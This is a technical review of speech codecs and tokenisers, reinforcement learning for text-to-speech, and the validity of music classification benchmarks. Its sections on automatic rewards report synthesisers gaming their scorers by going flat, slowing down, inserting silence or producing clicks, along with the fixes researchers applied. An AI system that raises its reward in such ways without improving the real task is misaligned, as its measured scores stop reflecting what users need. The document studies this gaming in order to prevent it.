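Tokens from a codec trained to reproduce sound are called *acoustic tokens*. *Semantic tokens* usually come from clustering the output of a self-supervised network such as HuBERT. Mousavi and colleagues point out that "semantic" is a misleading name, since these tokens mostly represent speech sounds rather than meanings. They work well for identifying words, but a system that turns them back into speech needs another source for the speaker's voice.

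Hybrid codecs try to keep both. SpeechTokenizer trains its first residual codebook to match HuBERT's features, a technique called *distillation*, and leaves the remaining detail to the later codebooks. Mimi distills features from WavLM. According to the survey *WavChat* (2024), Mimi's designers found that distillation made the first codebook better at distinguishing speech sounds but could harm sound quality. They blamed the residual design, in which the later codebooks have to correct the errors of a first codebook trained for another purpose. Mimi therefore has a separate codebook for the distilled features and a chain of seven residual codebooks that starts from the encoder's output.

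*SAC* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of token further. Its semantic stream has 12.5 tokens per second and comes from an existing tokeniser that was trained for speech recognition and left unchanged. An acoustic stream of 25 or 50 tokens per second learns to supply what the decoder still needs. The table shows some of the results on LibriSpeech, where the original recordings had a word error rate (WER) of 2.16%. Speaker similarity compares the outputs of a speaker verification network, and 1 is a perfect match.

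| Codec | Tokens per second | Bits per second | WER | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, first codebook only | 75 | 750 | 41.2% | 0.25 |
| SpeechTokenizer, first codebook only | 50 | 500 | 7.67% | 0.17 |
| EnCodec, eight codebooks | 600 | 6,000 | 2.36% | 0.89 |
| SpeechTokenizer, eight codebooks | 400 | 4,000 | 2.51% | 0.85 |
| Mimi, eight codebooks | 100 | 1,100 | 3.24% | 0.74 |
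| SAC | 37.5 | 525 | 2.53% | 0.78 |
| SAC | 62.5 | 875 | 2.35% | 0.86 |

With one codebook each, SpeechTokenizer made less than a fifth as many errors as EnCodec, an ordinary acoustic codec, while using fewer bits. Distillation therefore seems to move the words into the first codebook. The speaker's voice was nearly absent from both outputs.

When Chen and colleagues decoded SAC's semantic tokens alone, the speech also kept the words but lost the speaker's voice. The WER rose only from 2.77% to 3.99% (measured with a different recogniser from the one in the table), but speaker similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.17, and all the speakers came out with much the same bass voice. They conclude that the semantic-only output contains no information about the speaker. The tokens themselves may still contain some, because the decoder could be ignoring it.

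The semantic tokens also lost some information about emotion. A simple classifier recognised emotions in one collection 61.8% of the time when given both streams, but 39.9% when given the semantic stream alone. It recognised spoken digits more than 99% of the time either way.

### A codec trained to discard noise

In all of these hybrids, the acoustic tokens still have to reproduce the background. Kwek, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanCodec*, instead trained a codec to leave it out. During training, they degrade a clean recording $x$ with echo, background noise, a filter that removes high frequencies, a lower sampling rate or MP3 compression, using each with a probability of one half. The codec receives the degraded copy $\tilde{x}$, but its target is the clean spectrogram $m(x)$:

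$$L_\text{mel} = \big\lVert m(x) - \hat{m}(\tilde{x}) \big\rVert_2$$

Storing the added noise cannot lower this loss, so training favours using the tokens for speech.

The codec has two encoders. One produces 12.5 tokens per second by rounding five numbers to eight levels each, which gives $8^5 = 32{,}768$ possible codes. The other summarises the whole clip in 256 numbers, which training pushes to match a speaker recognition network's representation of the voice. Two decoders take the tokens and the summary as input. The first rebuilds the spectrogram, and the second predicts WavLM's features so that the tokens preserve the words. Users can discard the second decoder after training.

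The table gives results on clean audiobook speech. WER here compares a recogniser's transcript of the copy with its transcript of the original. UTMOS automatically predicts listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Codec | Tokens per second | WER | Speaker similarity | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | | 0% | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| CleanCodec | 12.5 | 2.7% | 0.86 | 4.32 |
| Kanade | 12.5 | 4.0% | 0.65 | 4.22 |
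| FocalCodec | 12.5 | 8.3% | 0.45 | 4.21 |
| WavTokenizer | 40 | 9.0% | 0.62 | 3.81 |
| Mimi | 100 | 3.5% | 0.72 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-TTS-Tokenizer | 200 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 4.27 |

CleanCodec's token rate understates how much data it stores, because it leaves out the summary of the clip. The tokens amount to 187.5 bits per second. If each of the summary's 256 numbers takes 16 bits, a ten-second clip needs about another 410 bits per second, more than twice as much as the tokens. The summary adds little to a language model's workload, since it takes up only one position in the input, but leaving it out makes the compression comparison with Mimi uneven. Kanade also stores a separate summary, so comparing CleanCodec with Kanade is fairer.

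Kwek and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out how much each contributed:

| Version | WER | Speaker similarity | Spectrogram error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 2.7% | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Without noise removal | 3.4% | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Without predicting WavLM's features | 8.1% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Without matching the speaker network | 2.8% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Learning to discard noise helped, and it made the spectrogram less faithful, as expected when a codec no longer copies everything. But the other two objectives mattered more for the words and the voice. Even without noise removal, CleanCodec did better than Kanade on both, so most of its lead must come from other parts of the design.

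Kwek and colleagues also trained a small speech synthesiser on each codec's tokens. The one using CleanCodec had a word error rate of 3.9%, against 5.6% with Kanade and 9.1% with the Qwen3 tokeniser. It ran 17 times as fast as the Qwen3 synthesiser because of its low token rate, and Kanade's synthesiser was just as fast. They acknowledge that longer training might narrow the gaps in quality.

Raising the token rate partly undid CleanCodec's separation of words from voice. When CleanCodec converted recordings to a new voice, similarity to that voice was 0.81 at 12.5 tokens per second but 0.70 at 62.5, apparently because the tokens began to store information about the original speaker again. However, the lower rate led to more errors on unfamiliar material. On a multilingual collection, the WER was 12.1% at the lower rate and 5.4% at the higher one.

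### Prosody and chords

Semantic tokens are compact partly because they leave out detail, some of which may be relevant. *Prosody* is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, which can turn a statement into a question or show which word matters. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) changed the prosody of recordings and counted how many tokens changed. They made the tokens by clustering the output of four self-supervised networks, including HuBERT and ContentVec, the version of HuBERT trained to ignore the speaker.

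Raising the pitch of a single word by 15% changed about 13% of HuBERT's tokens for that word with 2,000 clusters, and 6% with 100. It changed 7% of ContentVec's tokens with 2,000 clusters. ContentVec's tokens differed 25% less than HuBERT's between people reading the same sentence, but they were also 45% less sensitive to the emphasised word. ContentVec's training treats random changes of pitch as irrelevant, which probably made the model less sensitive to intonation as well as to the speaker.

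Making a whole sentence louder hardly changed the tokens for three of the four networks, while making one word louder changed more tokens. Ignoring overall loudness is often right, since loudness depends on how far away the microphone is, and emphasis depends on the contrast between words. Many systems also merge repeated tokens, which erases how long a sound lasted and turns a drawn-out "so" into an ordinary one.

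Even when tokens change with stress, a model may not be able to identify the stressed word from them, though a few changed tokens might be enough. Onda and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the tokens' sensitivity rather than what a model can recover from them, and earlier studies disagree about whether semantic tokens retain prosody. If the tokens don't retain it, a synthesiser has to invent the intonation, whatever rewards are used in its later training.

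They found two ways to make the tokens more sensitive to prosody. Clustering emotional speech instead of neutral speech usually worked, but also made the tokens more sensitive to the speaker. Averaging HuBERT's output over 9 or 11 frames before clustering did better with 2,000 clusters, making the tokens more sensitive to prosody and less sensitive to the speaker. The averaging may have helped because intonation changes more slowly than individual speech sounds.

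Music raises the same problem. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Music Tokenization* that targets taken from speech networks may miss musical structure. WavLM did worse than three networks trained on music at tasks such as identifying the key, chords and genre. But clustering removed chord information even from the output of one of the networks trained on music. A classifier identified chords with an accuracy of 0.542 from that network's continuous output and 0.171 after clustering, although it could still label the general style of the music about as well.

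Their codec, MuSeC, combines these clusters with 16 acoustic codebooks, which brought chord accuracy back to 0.365. XCodec-YuE, a codec with speech-derived targets, reached 0.348 at a similar bitrate, so those targets had not lowered its chord accuracy much. MuSeC had a clearer advantage in transcribing lyrics.

MuSeC also illustrates the conflict between reproducing sound and predicting tokens. A version without the clusters reproduced the music slightly better, but a language model's first guess at the next token was right only 58.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% with the clusters. The reported perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model was choosing between, was 6.5 without the clusters and 1.7 with them. Both measures cover only the first codebook, which holds clusters in one version and acoustic codes in the other. The perplexities may also be unreliable, because the value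 reported for another codec is 1.575, while its reported accuracies imply about 3 or more.

### Imperceptible or unwanted

Kwek and colleagues call background noise, echo and microphone quality "perceptually unimportant", and elsewhere describe what their codec discards as imperceptible. Yet people can hear the background noise in a recording made in a noisy café. Traditional codecs do remove sounds that people can't hear, and Mousavi and colleagues note that engineers tuned them with listening tests. Listeners can determine whether a detail is imperceptible by trying to tell the copy from the original, but whether an audible detail is unwanted depends on what someone will use the recording for.

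Kwek and colleagues report no listening test, and UTMOS is a poor substitute because it doesn't compare the copy with the original. On a Mandarin collection, FocalCodec's output scored 3.68 and the original recordings 2.68, even though the codec had garbled 15% of the characters and speaker similarity was only 0.24. Park and colleagues found that two other codecs, XCodec2 and BigCodec, scored 3.32, compared with 3.09 for the originals. They think these decoders change speech to resemble the clean recordings in their training data. A podcast listener may like the result, but it no longer accurately records how the person sounded.

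The training data also determine what a codec treats as clean. About a quarter of CleanCodec's training speech comes from LibriTTS-R, a collection of audiobooks already cleaned by restoration software, so the codec's standard of good speech comes partly from that software. In music, Chen, Ma and colleagues class key, beat and chords as "acoustic" content and genre, emotion and lyrics as "semantic", according to the network layers in which each was easiest to detect, although a jazz pianist would probably consider chords more than acoustic detail.

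It makes sense for a voice assistant to discard café noise, but an emergency operator may need to hear breaking glass behind the caller, and a deepfake detector may need the faint mouth noises between words. Separate token streams don't fully solve this. In SAC, for example, the acoustic tokens contain both the voice and the background, so dropping them loses both. Before adopting a codec, a developer can test whether its tokens keep the details the task requires by training classifiers to detect them. Anyone who plans to store only the tokens should run this test before deleting the recordings, because a decoder can't recover sounds that the encoder discarded.

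## Speech synthesis trained on automatic rewards

Many text-to-speech systems consist of a language model that predicts speech tokens one after another and a decoder that turns the tokens into sound. Developers first train the language model on recordings and their transcripts to give high probability to the tokens of real speech. To generate speech, the model picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it reads the same sentence a little differently each time. Some readings skip a word, and some never stop. To make good readings more common, developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning with an automatic scorer.

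### Learning from several readings of one sentence

A widely used method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares readings of the same text. The model reads a sentence several times, often eight, and the scorer gives each reading a reward $r_i$. Subtracting the group's average gives the reading's *advantage*:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Training raises the probability of the tokens in readings with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Many developers also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here is an invented group of four readings:

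| Reading | Reward | Advantage | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.18 |
| One slurred word | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.39 |
| One wrong word | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks off halfway | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.57 |

The reading with the wrong word changes nothing, because its reward happens to equal the average.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count for more. If four good readings score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, the best and worst get +1.41 and −1.41, almost as far from zero as the reading that broke off. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) leaves out the division because it can bias training according to how hard each prompt is.

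Most developers also penalise the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself, $\pi_\text{start}$, made before this stage. Apart from a limit on the size of each update, the model $\pi$ learns to raise

$$J = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \ln \pi(o_i \mid y) \; - \; \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\text{start})$$

where $o_i$ is one of $G$ readings of the text $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

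### What the usual rewards leave out

Inworld's reward adds up three scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R = e^{-2.5\,\text{WER}} + \frac{\cos(v, \hat{v}) + 1}{2} + \frac{\text{DNSMOS} - 1}{4}$$

One reward depends on the word error rate (WER) of a speech recogniser's transcript of the synthetic speech. It is 1 when the transcript has no errors and 0.78 when the WER is 10%. Another is the similarity between the target speaker's voice and the synthetic one. A third is DNSMOS, a prediction of how listeners would rate the speech.

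Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SwanVoice*, use the average of two scores:

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(e^{-E_\text{phone}} + \cos(v, \hat{v})\right)$$

$E_\text{phone}$ is the error rate for speech sounds and tones rather than written words. This suits Mandarin, where one character can have several pronunciations. The paper states that neither score targets expressiveness.

A reward based on speech recognition misses emphasis, because the recogniser writes the same four words whether someone stresses "I" or "never" in "I never said that". Speaker similarity compares compact summaries of two voices, so it captures little about rhythm or emphasis. Another possible reward is predicted quality. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses one such prediction, UTMOS, as its only reward. Naturalness is hard to predict, though. In *GSRM*,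 Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) split the human raters of each clip into two groups and found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' average ratings. The correlation was 0.22 for a network trained to predict the ratings and −0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is another sign that audio language models are unreliable judges of speech.

### Gains in intelligibility

Rewards from a speech recogniser make synthetic speech easier for recognisers to transcribe correctly. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned two open models using 4,000 written sentences and no new recordings. Their reward combined the character error rate with the recogniser's confidence in the correct text. For one model, Llasa-1B, the character error rate in Chinese fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, and the word error rate in English fell from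 4.95% to 2.17%.

Whisper provided the reward and also scored the English speech, so the English gain could partly reflect peculiarities of Whisper. A different recogniser scored the Chinese speech, which makes that gain more convincing. Real recordings had a character error rate of 1.33% on the same Chinese test, so by this measure the tuned model had already matched human speech.

Other teams report smaller gains. Inworld's two models had WERs of 7.9% and 6.9% after supervised training. These fell to 6.3% and 5.1% after the full training process, which included reinforcement learning. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded low WER and high speaker similarity. The average error fell from 5.41% to 5.01% in nine languages, but rose slightly, from 22.36% to 22.53%, in thirteen others that were rarer in the training data.

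### A Korean voice that went flat

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, found that a recogniser reward could lower errors and ruin the delivery. They trained Llasa-1B on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, then on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer conversations. Next they applied GRPO with 1.6 million text prompts. Their reward had the same form as the one used by Liu and colleagues. It turns the CER $c$ and the recogniser's average loss on the correct text $\ell$ into scores between 0 and 1, and combines them in a weighted harmonic mean:

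$$U_c = 1 - \tanh(\tau_c c), \qquad U_\ell = e^{-\ell/\tau_\ell}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either score is low, so a model cannot make up for wrong words with high confidence elsewhere.

The researchers tested the results by asking 27 people to compare pairs of readings of 50 call-centre utterances and choose the reading with more natural pitch and flow. They converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which a higher number means more wins.

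| Version | CER | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| GRPO, recogniser reward | 2.20% | 753.7 |
| GRPO, recogniser and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |

Training with the recogniser reward produced the lowest character error rate of any system tested, but also the lowest Elo rating, below three commercial synthesisers. The tuned model scored 396 points below the starting model, which on the usual Elo scale means that listeners would prefer the starting model about 91% of the time. The tuned voice's measured pitch also varied less than it did before tuning.

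The researchers then added speaker similarity to the reward, hoping to make the voice less monotonous. Similarity rose, but many readings continued long after the text ended because the model never produced the token that ends an utterance. Much of the 42.63% character error rate is therefore probably due to extra characters. Listeners, who judged only pitch and flow, still rated this version above the monotone one.

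It is unclear why rewarding similarity had this effect. Extra speech in the right voice does not lower a similarity score, but it should have lowered the recogniser score. Inworld combined similarity with WER and DNSMOS in a plain sum and reports that all three improved, so rewarding similarity does not always cause instability.

### Why a recogniser reward favours monotony

A lively reading stretches some sounds, slurs others and varies the pitch, all of which can cause recognition errors. Suppose the recogniser gets one word wrong in 6% of lively readings and 2% of flat ones, and a reading with a wrong word gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. The average reward is then 0.97 for lively readings and 0.99 for flat ones. In a group with equal numbers of both, flat readings have an average advantage of +0.01 and lively ones −0.01. The difference is tiny, but nothing in the reward offsets it,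 and training repeats it over many sentences.

The confidence score is also likely to favour careful, even speech, because that is easiest to recognise. Liu and colleagues found that most readings already had a perfect character error rate (CER) score, but their confidence scores still varied. Among readings with no errors, the one with the highest confidence score therefore gets the highest reward. Dividing by the standard deviation can then turn small differences in confidence into large advantages. Mandarin recognisers need pitch to identify the tone of each syllable, which helps tell words apart, but they don't need the melody of the sentence.

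Training on such rewards does not always make speech monotonous, however. After Liu and colleagues trained their other model, CosyVoice2, with the same form of reward, listeners rated it more natural in all four languages tested (4.43 out of 5 in English, up from 4.22). The naturalness of Llasa-1B, from the model family whose Korean speech became flat, did not improve significantly. In a blind test by Cai and colleagues, listeners also gave similar ratings before and after training on WER and similarity.

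The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since the Korean experiment used 400 times as many prompts. The models' designs may matter too. CosyVoice2's language model predicts semantic tokens, and a separate network, which GRPO leaves unchanged, supplies much of the acoustic detail. Llasa's tokens describe the whole sound, so tuning can change more of it. The Korean model had also just learned a conversational style, so its speech was livelier to begin with and tuning could flatten it more.

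### Slow speech, silence and clicks

Monotony is one of several ways to raise a reward without reading better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS*, note that synthesisers tend to slow down because recognisers make fewer mistakes on slow speech. They added a reward for staying close to the median length of the group:

$$R_\text{length} = -\frac{|T_i - T_\text{median}|}{T_\text{median}}$$

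In their best set-up, this lowered the WER slightly, from 3.38% to 3.33% in Chinese and from 5.40% to 5.28% in English, and kept the speech from slowing down. But it compares readings only with one another, so it would not penalise a group in which every reading was slow.

Another kind of reward favours silence. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, trained a model to replace words in a recording. To make the new words blend in, they rewarded tokens that a frozen speech synthesiser found likely:

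$$r_\text{likely} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(s_t \mid \text{text}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

Silence is easy to predict because more silence usually follows it. If the synthesiser gives each of 20 speech tokens a probability of 0.2, the reward, which is the average log-probability per token, is −1.61. Adding 80 tokens of silence with a probability of 0.95 each raises it to −0.36. Repeating a sound can raise the reward in the same way.

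Ren and colleagues anticipated this problem and did not train a version with the likelihood reward alone, so they did not measure its severity. They added a WER reward and gave zero reward to any reading whose WER was above 20% or whose length differed from the original's by more than 20%. With the combined reward, the WER for insertions fell from 4.70% to 4.50% on basic edits, and listeners' ratings rose from 3.86 to 4.01. The length rule requires a recording of the right length for comparison, which a developer tuning on new text doesn't have.

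Rewarding a synthesiser for emotion can also introduce unwanted sounds. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a synthesiser trained to score highly on an emotion classifier produced audible mouth clicks and harsh "p" and "t" sounds. Listeners rated it 3.65 for emotion and 3.61 for naturalness, compared with 3.52 and 3.72 for a model trained only on emotional recordings, though the difference in naturalness was within the margin of error. The researchers then made the classifier harder to exploit by training it with softer labels, mixed clips and small disturbances to its internal representation. The synthesiser trained with this classifier scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness.

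### Asking listeners

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) replaces the automatic scorer with human choices. People hear two readings of a sentence and pick the better one, and training widens the gap in probability between the preferred reading $y^+$ and the rejected one $y^-$:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_\text{start}(y^+)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_\text{start}(y^-)} \right] \right)$$

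Here $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and falls as the preferred reading becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The comparison with $\pi_\text{start}$ limits how far the model drifts from it.

Shin and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each with 200 new pairs of readings from the latest version of the model. Listeners rated all three resulting versions far higher than the GRPO model. The first round began from the original model, which had not lost its natural prosody, although the researchers describe the result as restoring it. The versions from rounds 1 and 3 had lower Elo ratings than the original model, and all three versions made more errors than it did.

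Only round 2 scored higher than the original. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The 596 votes were spread over nine systems, so each system took part in only about 130 comparisons, too few to be confident of such a small lead. The experiment is good evidence that training on a few hundred human choices is safer than training on a recogniser reward, but weak evidence that it improves a model that already sounds natural.

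Developers can also train a scorer on human choices and use it as often as they like. Shen and colleagues collected 31,000 expert ratings to train one. They report that their scorer was nearly as consistent as human raters and made a spoken dialogue model sound more natural, but few developers can afford that many ratings.

### Learning the reward from expert recordings

Some listeners tire too quickly to make hundreds of comparisons. To develop a Cantonese voice for older adults, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead asked healthcare professionals to record 125 passages twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in a neutral news style (*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*). The researchers trained a network to score the first style higher, then used its score and a pronunciation score as rewards in training the voice. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated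 the results.

| Version | Silence | Total length | CER | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' recordings | 5.4 s | 19.3 s | 9.08% | 3.45 |
| Supervised training only | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 4.91% | 3.55 |
| GRPO, fixed reward | 11.5 s | 27.6 s | 6.99% | 2.70 |
| GRPO, updated reward | 5.4 s | 19.6 s | 3.86% | 3.78 |

The professionals spoke slowly, and the model trained on the fixed reward exaggerated this by inserting long pauses. In a published example, the scorer gave the model's speech 3.50 and the real recording 2.67.

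The scorer had given high scores to exaggerated pauses. The researchers fixed this by repeatedly adding the model's own readings to the scorer's training data, labelled as worse than the professionals' speech but better than the neutral style. The method needs only an hour and a half of recordings, but it requires repeatedly retraining the scorer. Most of the improvement over the untuned model, which was rated 2.53, came from ordinary supervised training on the professionals' recordings.

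### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards can prevent gains in one quality from worsening another. *VoiceTTA* (2026), which adapts a synthesiser to a new voice, reports a word error rate (WER) of 3.10% and a speaker similarity of 0.43 with a reward for intelligibility alone. With rewards only for similarity and for variation in pitch and loudness, similarity rises to 0.67, but the WER rises to 7.04%. All the rewards together give a WER of 3.12% and a similarity of 0.64, both close to the better of the earlier results.

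Current systems often reward timing as well as words. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines rewards for content, length, variety and prosody. The prosody reward covers pauses and how fast the speech moves through the text. *M5-TTS* (2026) rewards speaker similarity and pauses. It also assigns each recognition error to the stretch of speech where it occurred, so one mispronounced word doesn't count against the whole reading.

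A narrow reward can work if the property is easy to check. *EmphTTS* (Li, Silas and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for stressing the words marked in the text, for low WER and for speaker similarity. The F1 score from a separate emphasis detector rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and WER on a general test fell from 4.82% to 3.30%. Listeners preferred the system's emphasis after GRPO to its emphasis before by 43.7% to 30.0%, with the rest undecided. Ratings of overall human-likeness did not change. GRPO adjusted only the part of the system that sets the length of the speech, so it could do little damage to the voice.

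Cai and colleagues wanted to reward delivery more broadly, so they had listeners rank six synthesisers reading the same sentences in the same voices. They used four of these systems to train a critic, which scores a reading by comparing it with a human recording of the same sentence. The critic also learned to give lower scores to readings whose pauses had been shortened by software, so a model could raise its score by speaking for longer. To prevent this, the researchers penalised readings more than 35% longer than the human one. In the blind test, listeners rated the resulting model well above both earlier versions, and the average error in the nine main languages fell again, from 5.01% to 4.86%. The critic needs a human recording of every training sentence, whereas a recogniser needs only the text.

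### Limits on drift

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is the most general safeguard, but a weak one. In a common version, if a token's original probability is $p_0$ and its new one is $p$, the penalty is

$$\beta \left( \frac{p_0}{p} - \ln \frac{p_0}{p} - 1 \right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 adds a penalty of about 0.02, which is small compared with advantages of around 1. Some systems, including *M5-TTS*, use $\beta = 0.01$.

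Han and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.1, and their model still learned to insert long pauses. Gao and colleagues used the same weight, and their GRPO model deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 training steps. A stronger penalty would slow such changes, but it would also slow improvements in pronunciation, because it penalizes any change to the model, whether or not the speech sounds better. Stopping early has the same drawback, and choosing when to stop requires a measure that isn't already part of the reward, such as regular listening tests.

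## Stating the target task and testing whether a system performs it

Listening tests can catch a badly chosen reward only if developers have decided what to listen for. Researchers who classify music met this problem early. Sturm's *The "Horse" Inside* (2016) calls a system a "horse", after Clever Hans, if it appears to solve a problem but does not. The usual evidence that a program recognises genre is that it reproduces a dataset's labels more often than guessing would. Sturm accepts that such a program has learned something, but many different rules can reproduce the same labels, so a high score is no evidence that the program uses the musical qualities that make a piece blues or disco.

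In 2002, Tzanetakis and Cook wrote that their classifiers identified musical genres about as well as people did. Their recordings, known as GTZAN, became the most widely used public dataset for genre classification.

### The faults of GTZAN

GTZAN has 1,000 half-minute music excerpts in ten genres, and it came without a list of artists or titles. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, counted 100 published works that had used it to evaluate classifiers. Only five of those by other researchers showed any sign that someone had listened to the excerpts.

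He identified 919 of the excerpts and found 50 exact repetitions, plus 21 pairs of excerpts from the same recording. One Queen recording is labelled both metal and rock, so any classifier that gives identical audio the same label must get one of them wrong. "Rapper's Delight", an early hip hop hit, is labelled disco. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and Bob Marley performs more than a third of the reggae. With a random split, a classifier could therefore do well on reggae by recognising Marley's voice.

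Sturm tested five classifiers on GTZAN and found that the dataset's faults did not affect them all in the same way. A higher score on GTZAN is therefore weak evidence that one classifier is better than another, although some researchers defended such comparisons by arguing that every classifier faced the same faults. The effect of repeated clips, for example, depends on how the classifier works. If a test clip also appears in the training set, a program that copies the label of the most similar training clip will benefit much more than one that models the average sound of each genre.

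### Altering what should not matter

Sturm uses the irrelevant transformations mentioned earlier, such as slight equalisation, to find out what an existing classifier relies on, which cleaning the dataset would not reveal. He tries one slight alteration after another until the classifier's answer changes.

This search is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each slight alteration of a clip has a 2% chance of changing a classifier's answer, 100 independent attempts have a $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$ chance of changing it at least once. One success proves that the altered property can matter, but to find out how often it matters, a researcher also needs the share of answers that change after a single random alteration.

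*Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) describes two systems that seem to have labelled music correctly by using irrelevant detail. One, a genre classifier, relied on sound too low for people to hear, which seems to have come from the way the data were collected. The other was meant to recognise ballroom dance rhythms but seems to have used tempo instead. Tempo predicts the label well because dancers expect each dance at a customary speed, but a waltz played slightly faster still has three beats to the bar.

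### Validity

Sturm and Flexer define *validity* as the truth of an inference made from evidence. It belongs to the claim and not to the dataset, so one experiment can support some claims and fail to support others. They use a standard division into four kinds:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example claim about dance classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Is the difference more than chance? | They do better than guessing |
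| Internal | Did the change under study cause the difference? | A new training method raised the score |
| Construct | Does the score measure the ability in the claim? | They recognise rhythm |
| External | Does the result hold elsewhere? | They will work on newer recordings |

In the paper, Sturm and Flexer report a small experiment on BALLROOM, a collection of 698 excerpts from dance CDs with labels for eight dances. They described each excerpt by 13 numbers that summarise how strongly its pattern of beats repeats after different delays. They trained seven simple classifiers on 488 excerpts and tested them on the other 210. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 72%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 16%. The classifiers clearly did better than guessing.

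On that split, the best classifier that modelled each dance with a bell curve had a higher average recall (72.3%) than the best one that copied labels from similar excerpts (68.7%). When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, the best bell-curve classifier did better in only about three in five. It would not have been valid to conclude from the original split that bell curves work better.

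The claim that the classifiers recognise rhythm has a different weakness. The 13 numbers depend on delays in seconds, so playing a waltz 10% faster shortens every delay by about 9% and gives the classifier different numbers for the same rhythm. Repeating the experiment with new random splits would not expose this dependence on tempo, because tempo predicts the dance in every split. Newer recordings might not expose it either. A decade later, other researchers built a larger version of BALLROOM from the same website, which provides a test of external validity, but a classifier that measures tempo will pass that test if dancers still expect the same tempos.

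### Deciding what the task is

Whether tempo is irrelevant depends on who will use the classifier. A dance teacher looking for music to waltz to needs the right tempo as well as the right rhythm, but a scholar tracing the history of waltz rhythms would want both slow and fast examples. Sturm asks researchers to settle such questions in advance by specifying a *use case*, which consists of the music, the form of the recordings, the possible answers and the criteria for success.

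His example is Shazam, an app that takes a ten-second recording of any song in its database and gives the artist, title and album. Success might mean naming the right song in a noisy place or selling more music. These criteria could favour different systems, so the developers need to choose a criterion before they test.

"Transcribe this child" can mean writing down which words the child said, or writing down the speech sounds, or phones, the child actually produced. *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes separate models for these two tasks, released in 2026 by DrivenData, a company that runs data science contests.

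| | Word-level model | Phonetic model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript when a child says "pasketti" | "spaghetti" | the sounds of "pasketti" |
| Typical use | reading assessments | screening for atypical speech development |
| Metric | word error rate | phone error rate |
| Training speech with matching labels | 372 hours | 116 hours |
| Error rate, ages 3–4 | 31% | 36% |
| Error rate, ages 5–7 | 11% | 32% |
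| Error rate, ages 8–11 | 10% | 21% |

The error rates in the two columns are not comparable, since one counts words and the other counts sounds. "Pasketti" has seven phones, and turning them into the standard pronunciation of "spaghetti" takes three edits. A model that writes the standard pronunciation therefore has a phone error rate of $3/7 \approx 43\%$ on this word, even though it has identified the word correctly. A speech therapist can't see the mispronunciation in that output, but for a reading test the mispronunciation is irrelevant detail.

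The tasks can still share training data. During training, DrivenData gave its phonetic model a second output that predicted words, so the model could also learn from 371 hours of speech that had only word transcripts. The finished model gives users only the phonetic output.

"Transcribe this meeting" also leaves decisions open, such as whether to keep words the speaker corrects. Suppose someone says "send it to Anna, no, to Maya". A court reporter should write all seven words, but someone taking minutes might write "send it to Maya". Each transcript may be exactly what its user wants, but its WER depends on the reference. If the reference is verbatim, the short version has three deletions and a WER of $3/7 \approx 43\%$. If the reference is the short version, the verbatim one has three insertions and a WER of $3/4 = 75\%$.

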